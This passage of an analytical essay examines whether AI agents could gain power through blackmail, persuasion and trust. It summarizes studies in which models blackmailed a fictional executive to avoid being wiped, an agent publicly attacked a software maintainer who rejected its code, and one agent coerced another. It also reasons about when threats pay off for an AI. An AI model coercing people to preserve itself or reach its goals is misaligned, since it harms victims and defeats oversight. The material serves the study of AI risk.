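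Refusing to pay works as a policy because the blackmailer can predict it. If the blackmailer's guesses were no better than a coin toss, the man who would pay would lose $35,000 on average and the man who would refuse would lose $40,000. With these numbers, refusing is better when the guesses are right more than about 53% of the time.

Häggström imagines a more powerful AI system ordering a paperclip-making machine to change its goal or lose its paperclips. He notes that the machine would give in under either of the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer theory that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have defended. Roughly, functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding what its decision procedure does everywhere, including in other agents' predictions of it. The threatening system can read the machine's source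 code, and if the code shows that the machine would refuse, the threatening system gains nothing by making the threat.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that this is bad advice for someone already facing a threat, because refusing then just makes things worse. Defenders reply that an agent with a reputation for refusing would seldom be threatened. Both points are right, but they answer different questions. It can be wise to become someone who always refuses, even though that person may regret it when a threat comes.

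Developers have to decide what an AI agent should do when somebody threatens it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes instructions for an agent always to give in to highly effective threats and never to feeble ones. The feeble ones include a protester's threat to stop watering his own houseplants unless a factory closes a product line, and a restaurant customer's demand for $10,000 not to ruin a meal. The rule is reasonable for a single encounter, but people who know that an agent follows it also know how strong a threat needs to be. A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the damage. The developer gives the agent something extra to protect that its owner doesn't care about, in the hope that people will threaten that instead. If someone then carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

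### What would be different for an AI agent

An AI agent would have some advantages as a blackmailer. An assistant that manages a person's email sees private correspondence as part of its job, while a human blackmailer usually has to find a secret by chance. With enough copies, it could also threaten thousands of people at once. If it could predict well who would give in, it could threaten only those people and avoid most of the failures that make threats risky for the blackmailer.

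Nobody can send an AI agent to prison, but the people who run it can switch it off, and its developer can withdraw every copy of the model at once. Each threat gives the victim a motive to report the agent and usually a written message as evidence, so an agent that threatens a thousand people is relying on all of them to keep quiet.

Karnofsky suggests in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems might use threats to win the cooperation of a few key people, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run large numbers of AI systems. But a threat reveals a system's aims, so making one is most dangerous when the system is just starting out and becomes most useful once it has little to fear from exposure.

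A blackmail victim has to believe that paying will keep the secret safe, and an AI agent would also find it hard to convince them of this. Software can copy a file any number of times without leaving a trace the victim could find, and the victim may doubt that the agent will still be running the same instructions next month.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known evidence on AI blackmail is *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025. The researchers gave AI models control of an email account at a fictional company and a goal to pursue there. Each model could learn from the emails that the company would wipe it at five o'clock that afternoon, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair. VentureBeat quotes a message in which Claude threatened to tell Johnson's wife and the board. The message ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this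 information remains confidential."

The study covered 16 models from several companies. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, gives the rates for five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A few models resorted to blackmail much less often, including OpenAI's o4-mini, at 1% of runs in an adapted version of the scenario. Simon Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reproduces the study's chart, in which each rate comes from 100 runs. A rate of 80% could therefore easily be eight points too high or too low, so GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1 are effectively tied.

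The models understood what they were doing. VentureBeat reports that Grok 3 Beta described using the affair as risky and unethical in its reasoning, and then decided that it was the most effective way to force a delay. The researchers also varied the scenario:

- Some models still resorted to blackmail when their replacement would have the same goal, so they had no conflict with the company over what to pursue.
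- Explicit instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced one model's rate from 96% to 37%.
- Claude blackmailed Johnson 55.1% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it concluded that it was in a test.

The last result may be less alarming than it first appears, because the researchers did not control what Claude believed. Something in a run may have made Claude both more suspicious and less inclined to blackmail anyone.

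Many people criticized the scenario as contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. Nolan quotes the researchers as saying they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm". A real employee who found the same emails could talk to a colleague, ask for a delay or look for another job. The researchers had also put the affair and the shutdown in a small set of emails, where any competent reader would connect them. Finding one useful secret among 40,000 dull messages would be a much better test of skill. At the time, Anthropic had seen no such behaviour outside experiments.

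The measured rate of blackmail also depends on what counts as blackmail. *Thought Branches* (2025) reused the shutdown scenario and sorted the models' responses into six strategies, ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It separated explicit blackmail from veiled threats, where a model uses private information as leverage without saying what will happen if the victim refuses. A veiled threat is easier to deny, but the victim may miss it.

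One response in Anthropic's study was bad blackmail. Instead of threatening Johnson, Claude Sonnet 3.6 emailed his wife about the affair, pretending to be an automated system following company policy. This might have caused enough chaos to delay the wipe, but it gave away the secret and left the model with nothing to bargain with.

### What newer models do

Most of the newest models from the leading American companies no longer blackmail anyone in this scenario. In 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in at most 1% of runs, even when their instructions said that no human would review their actions. But DeepSeek V3.2 still did so in 94% of runs. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports a blackmail rate of zero for every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onwards.

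A score of zero on a famous test can mean that a model behaves well or that it recognizes the test. Anthropic said it withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being evaluated (quoted in Willison, 2025). Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, add that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models.

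Those later models did not train on similar scenarios, which makes their scores more convincing. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked as well as training on imitations of the test, with about 1/28 as much text (3 million tokens).

Kutasov and colleagues also link the original blackmail to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. Given emails about an AI facing shutdown, an executive with a secret and a deadline, the model seems to have treated them as the start of a dramatic story and continued as the AI in such a story would. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation is right, the high blackmail rates in 2025 reflect familiarity with such stories at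 least as much as strategic skill.

A model that won't blackmail people for its own purposes may still help a user who wants to. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. This was a single run from a search designed to find bad behaviour, so it shows that such help is possible but not how common it is.

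### Would Kyle Johnson have given in?

The blackmail rates measure only attempts, because no real executive received the messages. But the same calculation as before can be applied to Johnson. He would lose very little by postponing a software change, while exposure of the affair could end his marriage and perhaps his job. On those facts alone he should agree at once, but he can lower q more easily than most victims can. If he has somebody cut off the model's access to email before five o'clock, the threat may disappear. Giving in would also leave the model running and able to make the same threat the next time someone wanted to replace it. A sensible Johnson might reply that he has cancelled the wipe, then carry it out early.

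In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether threats work on AI systems. They had one AI agent ask another to approve something that broke the rules, such as computer code with a security flaw. They told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or threats, and gave it ways to make refusal have bad consequences for the second agent or for a named human. Telling the agent to use threats raised the approval rate by about 6 percentage points, compared with 19 for persuasion and 31 for deception.

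Even the 6-point difference may overstate the effect of the threats. The threatening agents could keep trying after a refusal, while agents in the comparison group had to accept the first decision. Threats also nearly always came with arguments, and 42% of the conversations in the threat group included a false claim. Agents that threatened more did not do better. Gemini 3.1 Pro made threats in every conversation and got approval in 13% of them, compared with 18% for Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made a threat despite its instructions.

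When the second agent refused after a threat, it pointed out the coercion 80% of the time. When it approved, it never gave the threat as a reason. Smith and colleagues suggest that the arguments alone may have persuaded it, or that they may have given it a respectable excuse for backing down, which people and governments also like to have.

Threats had a larger effect when two agents were negotiating the time of a meeting as equals. The threatening agent got its preferred time in 54% of negotiations, compared with 3% when it negotiated fairly. But 45% of the negotiations ended with no meeting, although these agents also had less time to reach a deal than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stubborn opponent, and tended to propose a compromise that the threatening agent then turned down.

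These results may not carry over to human targets. People are easier to frighten than an AI model reviewing code, because a threat can endanger their marriage or keep them awake at night, but they are also more likely to remember who made it.

### Extortion with a human in charge

Criminals have already used AI to extort money from real victims. Anthropic announced in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) that it had found a large extortion operation that relied on Claude. The Hacker News (2025) reports that in July 2025 the culprit stole data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and threatened to publish it. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Japan Times (2025).

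Claude did a great deal of the technical work in the operation, but a human hacker decided to extort money, set Claude to work and stood to collect the payments. The operation is therefore good evidence that AI can help one person threaten many organizations in a short time, which would normally take a team, but poor evidence about what an AI agent could do for itself.

We also don't know how well the threats worked, because Anthropic did not say how many victims paid. If they paid at the 19% rate that Coveware reported for stolen data, about three of the seventeen would have paid a total of between $225,000 and $1.5 million at those prices. That would be a lot of money for one criminal, but Anthropic noticed the operation and stopped it, and the hacker could not control whether Claude remained available.

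### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026 an AI agent tried to pressure a stranger, apparently without anyone telling it to. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used piece of graphing software. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and because he had set the task aside for beginners to learn from. The agent then published a long blog post attacking him by name. It linked to the post in a comment telling Shambaugh, "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026).

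The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh summarizes the owner's account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had set up the agent to fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work, and usually sent it replies of five to ten words. The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. The agent's personality file described it as a "programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right, but no instruction to harm anybody.

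An anonymous owner has a motive to blame the software. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote the post while pretending to be an AI. His evidence includes the speed of the research and the style of the writing, and it does seem most likely that the agent acted on its own.

Lynch and colleagues describe the post as an attempt to coerce Shambaugh into changing his mind. It was not blackmail in the strict sense, because the agent did the damage first and used no secret. It was also a badly designed threat, because the agent did not offer to take the post down if he accepted the code. The post stayed up even after the agent published an apology. In the earlier calculation's terms, r was as high as q, so Shambaugh would have gained nothing by giving in.

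The post did hurt Shambaugh. He estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog without reading the original discussion. But those readers had no say over matplotlib. The maintainers did not accept the code, and after further discussion decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth including, whoever wrote it. Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to shut it down, and its account soon stopped posting.

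## Influence: how far AI can persuade people and win their trust

MJ Rathbun's blog post won over a fair number of strangers, but not the maintainers who could have accepted its code. To achieve something through influence, an agent has to get the right people's attention, change what they believe, get them to act on it, and often keep their support for months. In October 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. "Superhuman persuasion" could mean any of these four abilities, and an agent could be very good at one but very bad at another.

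Most experiments on AI persuasion pay people to take part, so they start with people who are already reading the message. Suppose instead that a café owner who wants a late licence writes to the 1,000 households nearby. A hundred read the letter, twenty are persuaded, five write to the council, and one is still helping a year later when the licence comes up for review. A letter twice as convincing might persuade forty households instead of twenty, but it would make no difference to the 900 that threw it away unread.

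### Changing opinions

In December 2025, *Science* published the largest set of experiments on AI persuasion to that date. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics with one of 19 AI models. Each person rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. In the average version of the experiment, opinion moved 9.4 points towards the side the model argued for. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

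The researchers then looked at what made a model more persuasive. Larger models did slightly better, gaining about 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Special training could do more. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least a dozen possible replies and sent the one predicted to change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. So persuasiveness does not seem to depend closely on general intelligence, at least among these models.

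Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person, which many people fear most, added less than a point.

The number of checkable claims a model made best predicted how much it persuaded people, with each extra claim associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. But the extra claims were less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every advantage would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

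Lying did not seem to help. A model instructed to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model without those instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

In experiments published in *Nature* the same month, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had AI models argue for real candidates before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that the 2,306 participants in the American experiment knew the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the American effect at 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved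 likely Trump voters 3.9 points in about six minutes.

The effect was much larger, more than 10 points, for a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, though that experiment had only 500 participants, according to *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science*. The difference still makes sense, since most Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for years and had probably given little thought to drug laws on psychedelics. An agent may therefore find it easiest to influence people on matters they know little about, which include many practical decisions, such as which supplier an office should use.

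### AI against people who want to win

A model doesn't have to be more persuasive than a person to change minds. Early comparisons gave conflicting results on which was more persuasive, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the conflict to differences in context. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot was about as persuasive on immigration as a three-minute video of a teacher. It was also no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. By August 2025, newer models were more persuasive than a human advocate's video of that length, according to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026).

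Comparing AI with people who can reply and have a reason to persuade is fairer than comparing it with a video. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to take a ten-question quiz while a persuader in a chat window tried to steer them towards a particular answer. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid for succeeding, and had to argue for the wrong answer on about half the questions.

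Quiz takers went along with Claude 67.5% of the time and with the human persuaders 59.9% of the time. The difference was largest when the persuader argued for a wrong answer (45.7% for Claude, 35.4% for humans). People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right, while those Claude tried to mislead got 55.1% right. A second model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over the human persuaders.

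Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger human opponents. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to research these in advance, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. They also recruited canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive tenth. The table gives the average shift in opinion on policy questions, compared with a chat about something else.

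| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It may have helped a little, but they still lost. None of the 275 people in the experiments with ordinary workers, tournament players and debaters had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

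The AI's advantage over the debaters came mostly from speed. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second. When the researchers slowed the AI to the debaters' pace and limited its messages to the same length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. It then did exactly as well as the coached debaters, which is still impressive because they were world-class.

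Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied.

All of this took place in writing and between strangers. The canvassers normally talk to donors, but in the experiment they had to type. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or friends trying to persuade each other. It is fair to call AI superhuman at changing strangers' opinions in a text conversation, but we don't know how it would compare with a good estate agent talking to a buyer in person.

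### Getting people to act

The café owner needs his neighbours to write to the council as well as agree with him. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Almost 15,000 British adults took part. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the campaign. In the first experiment, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. In a second experiment, which used different persuasion strategies, the increase was 19.7 points.

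The versions of the AI that changed people's opinions most were no better than the others at getting them to sign. Presenting many facts was among the best ways to change an opinion but the worst of eight strategies for getting a signature, though it still added 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act did better, and a mixture of all the methods did best, at 23.7 points.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had disagreed, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. An agent that needs people to act may therefore do better to look for existing supporters than to convert opponents. For the café owner, that would mean finding neighbours who already like the idea but haven't written yet.

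AI has also beaten professionals at raising money. In the last of the experiments with canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. A conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7p, and one with Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21p.

A signature and 21p are small things to ask for. To take over a building or a bank account, an agent would need people to lend money, sign leases or break their employer's rules, and people think harder when they have more to lose. The same techniques may work less well for these requests, but they could still work. Fraudsters persuade people to hand over their savings, though this usually takes much longer than seven minutes.

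### What a few points are worth

The number of votes changed by a three-point shift on a scale of 0 to 100 depends on how many people are near the middle. Somebody who moves from 30 to 33 will still vote for the other candidate, so the shift doesn't mean that 3% of people change sides. If opinion followed a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 30, a three-point shift would move about 4% of people across the midpoint. Among a million voters, that would be 40,000 people, and the gap between the candidates would change by 80,000, because each person takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If most voters were close to 0 or 100, as firm party supporters are, far fewer would switch.

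A small shift in opinion is much less useful to an agent that needs to persuade one particular person. A planning officer who feels three points warmer towards the café will probably still refuse the licence. Larger effects improve the odds. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, 48% of people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. But those people had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy, while the officer might have to explain the decision to angry residents.

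The effects also fade. Several of the experiments asked people again later:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the AI's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Chen and colleagues | 5 weeks | 57% |
| British political issues, 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| 2024 US election, reported by Vargiu and Nai | 1 month | About a third |
| British policy questions, 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

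In the last case, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's lasting advantage was about 1.5 points. When the people who had talked about Save the Children got a new £1 bonus four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

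### Getting a reply

In everyday life, voters can ignore a campaign, and they mostly do. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in which American campaigns contacted people by home visit, phone or post. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in general elections was zero. Contact worked when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had put great effort into finding persuadable voters. It also worked long before election day, but that effect wore off.

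Campaigns do a little better at getting supporters to vote. Text messages raised turnout in the 2018 American midterm elections by a quarter of a percentage point, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly, study finds*.

These experiments predate modern chatbots, so they can't rule out that an AI would do better, but they show how easily an effect can disappear outside the laboratory. Voters in a presidential election have already heard most of the arguments, hear the other side's reply the next day, and are usually doing something else when a campaign message arrives.

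A campaign in Wisconsin gives some idea of how many people will talk to a political chatbot. Before the state's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent messages from an AI assistant to more than 1.1 million voters the group thought were undecided. Just over 10,000 of them (about 0.9%) replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). Taylor won easily, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the assistant contributed.

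If 4% of those 10,000 people changed their vote, the assistant gained about 400 votes. In 2019, about 6,000 votes decided a race for the same court. Reversing that result would have required 3,000 people to change sides, which at 4% means 75,000 conversations. At the 2026 reply rate, the campaign would have had to text more than 8 million people, which is more than Wisconsin's population of about 6 million. Undecided voters are nearer the middle than most, so 4% may be too low for them. Even if the rate were three times as high, the campaign would have had to text nearly 3 million people.

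Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation, using the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. They estimated that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they thought ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because a campaign can always buy more advertising but can't easily find more people who want to chat. As with campaign spending, being more persuasive is most useful to the side that can get people's attention.

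AI might help find people who can be persuaded. Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe a campaign that ran early experiments to discover which voters it could persuade. In one state's presidential race, choosing voters this way gained 5.6 more votes per hundred conversations than choosing them by polling and intuition. An agent that could hold thousands of conversations cheaply could run many more such experiments, provided it could find out whether the conversations had persuaded people.

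### A separate conversation with everybody

One reply is that an AI isn't limited to a single text or visit. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes bots that imitate a candidate's way of speaking, talk to thousands of voters at once, and record what each one wants from a politician. No human candidate could promptly answer a million people, but Tom Carroll, whose company built the Wisconsin assistant, told Deseret News (2026) that anyone who receives a text can write back at any time until the election and get an immediate answer.

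Repeated conversations could make up for fading, but only up to a point. Suppose each conversation moves a person's opinion by 10 points, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains when the next one takes place a month later. The total shift is 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it never reaches 17. This assumes that the tenth conversation is as effective as the first, which seems optimistic, since most people are tired of hearing about a ballot measure long before then.

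In the quiz experiment, Claude's success rate began about 13 points above the human persuaders' but fell by about a point with each question. Theirs did not change, so Claude's lead had shrunk to around 4 points by the tenth question. People seem to have learned that Claude was sometimes misleading them. When quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their later compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. The same experience with a human persuader hardly changed compliance.

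But there was no clear decline on the questions where Claude was arguing for the right answer. An AI can therefore keep its influence by being accurate nearly all the time. Good advisers keep their clients this way, but confidence tricksters also pay out on the first few investments before disappearing with the last one.

A better reply is that some AI systems already have people's attention. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and they start the conversations themselves. The company that runs a popular chatbot therefore doesn't have to contact strangers and hope for a 1% response, as an unknown agent with an email account would. The same model could have much more influence as a popular chatbot than as an unknown agent.

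### Trust without persuasion

People follow a satnav's directions without asking for reasons, because it has usually been right and checking every turn would defeat the purpose of having one. An AI adviser can gain influence in the same way, with little need for skill at argument. If power comes mostly from trust and authority, as Patel claims, this kind of influence may matter more than the ability to win debates.

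People can keep trusting a machine after seeing it make a mistake. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an exit they didn't know instead of leaving the way they had come in. Half of them had watched it lose its way a few minutes earlier. A sign on the robot labelled it as an emergency guide, and they may have given the sign more weight than the mistake.

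People often use chatbots for advice. In a 2025 study of ChatGPT, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that about 29% of messages asked for practical guidance, such as how to do something or what to try next. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* cites surveys in which 10 to 15% of Americans reported using chatbots to learn about elections. Its team gave voters in California and Texas an AI guide built on non-partisan information, and the voters rated it accurate, trustworthy and unbiased.

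A trusted chatbot may not influence votes if it is neutral. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave Californian voters a chatbot that answered questions about the 2024 referendums from the official guide. It improved their answers to detailed questions but had no clear effect on how they voted. A chatbot that favoured one side only by leaving out unfavourable facts would start with the same trust.

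Companionship is another source of influence, and it provides the continuing contact that political campaigns lack. Estimates of how many people use AI this way vary widely with the definition. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American organization that studies children's use of media, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion. The Pew Research Center reported in February 2026 that 12% of American teenagers had got emotional support or advice from a chatbot. In the ChatGPT study, only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, but with about 2.5 billion messages sent a day, that was nearly 50 million a day.

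None of these figures measures what a companion could get somebody to do. Friends are often persuasive because of the friendship, and a person might take a companion's suggestion about a job or a loan without seeing it as persuasion. People might also enjoy talking to a companion but ignore its advice, as many do with their friends.

People can rely on AI while disliking it in general, just as many people dislike banks but keep their money in one. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a May 2026 poll by Siena University and *The New York Times* in which 16% of registered voters thought AI was mostly good and 35% thought it was mostly bad.

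### Whom people trust

Knowing that the persuader is a machine makes little difference to how persuasive it is. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, and it was equally persuasive to both groups. In the *Nature* experiment, the AI changed American voters' minds even though they knew it was trying to.

Suspicion about an AI's motives does matter. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics. It was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased. People may not mind that an adviser wants to convince them, as long as they don't think it is working for the other side. Being an AI could even help, because a chatbot has no obvious party loyalty or sales commission.

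People can also learn to be more careful. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had participants play the part of a language model in training before they met a persuasive AI. This cut the AI's odds of success by 42%, which would turn a 50% success rate into about 37%. The result was barely statistically significant, so the true benefit could be much smaller.

An agent with a hidden aim would therefore have good reason to keep it hidden, and its influence could fall quickly if someone discovered the aim. The damage might spread well beyond the person who found out, because every copy of a model has the same name. Bank customers can ask for a different clerk if one cheats, but users can't easily single out one copy of a model to avoid.

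It isn't always clear whether people trust an AI agent or the company behind it. The clerks at Andon Market could rely on the company behind the AI that hired them. Someone who asks a bank's chatbot about a mortgage is probably trusting the bank. But users of AI companions get to know a particular personality and may care very little about who made it.

Whoever runs the model can still use that trust. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies that supply persuasive AI could decide which positions their models argue for, and so gain influence even if everyone had equal access to the models. A company could also change an AI companion's instructions overnight, and the user would keep confiding in what seemed to be the same friend.

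In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. So people's attachment to a model can change what a large company does, apparently without the model asking for anything. But the attachment did not give GPT-4o lasting control over its future, and OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

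## What intelligence and resources may fail to overcome

OpenAI retired GPT-4o even though many people were attached to it. An agent with skill, money and influence can also fail because nobody can predict the results of its plan, because the plan depends on tests or construction that take years, because the plan would hurt people who can block it, or because police, banks and governments try to stop it.

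### Why long forecasts fail

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that many systems are chaotic, which means that a small error in what we know about them grows exponentially. They are responding to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined a mind that knew the position of everything in the universe and could calculate the whole future from it. If the world worked like that, an intelligent enough agent could plan every step in advance.

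Suppose the number of rabbits on an island follows a simple rule. If x is this year's number, as a share of the most the island can hold, next year's share is:

4 × x × (1 − x)

Rabbits multiply when there are few of them and starve when there are too many. A forecaster who knows the rule perfectly measures the population as 0.300 when it is actually 0.301.

| Year | Forecast | What happens |
|---|---|---|
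| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

The forecast is roughly right for the first few years and then goes badly wrong. In year ten the forecaster expects an almost empty island, but it is more than half full. Thinking harder would not have helped, because the forecaster already knew the rule and did the sums correctly. A better count would help only a little, because errors under this rule double about once a year on average. Ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000, so a count 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about ten years.

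Weather is the classic real example of a limit on prediction that would apply to any mind, however intelligent. Beyond about ten days, a place's historical averages predict its weather better than a detailed forecast does. Better instruments can extend that range a little, but Heninger and Johnson point out that no measurement is perfect, and that uncertainty about individual atoms can eventually grow into uncertainty about things as large as storms.

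They also suggest that parts of human behaviour may be chaotic, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for a long time. This is more speculative, because researchers do not know how much of the brain's activity is chaotic. It is also less reassuring than it sounds, because confidence tricksters manipulate people without being able to predict their thoughts days in advance.

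### Correcting course

Several online commenters on the essay replied that an agent seldom needs a long forecast. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she keeps it where she can control it. Similarly, an agent on the rabbit island could count the rabbits every year and add or remove a few. After one year the forecaster's error is still less than 0.002, which is easy to correct.

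People manage most things by correcting course as they go, and an agent can probably do the same, but only while it can still see what is happening and act on it. If a company closes the agent's email account, the agent loses both abilities at once.

Opponents also adjust their plans, and one reader pointed out that an opponent who checks more often can undo a cleverer agent's work with much less intelligence. For example, an agent might spend a month turning a school's governors against their current caterer, and the caterer might undo this by phoning the chairwoman on the morning of the vote.

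Opponents can also make themselves unpredictable. Someone who rolls a die to choose each throw in rock-paper-scissors will, on average, win a third of the games, lose a third and draw a third, even against a superintelligence. This works because all three throws are equally good. In most real decisions some options are better than others, and a bank that decided at random whether to honour its customers' payments would lose its customers. Random checks are more practical, since a fraudulent agent can't plan around an audit if even the auditors don't know when it will happen.

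### AI against the best forecasters

Metaculus, a website where people forecast world events, runs contests open to humans and AI systems. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won it.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a more controlled comparison, found a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots roughly level. The professionals were ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The bots had been about 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 behind in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

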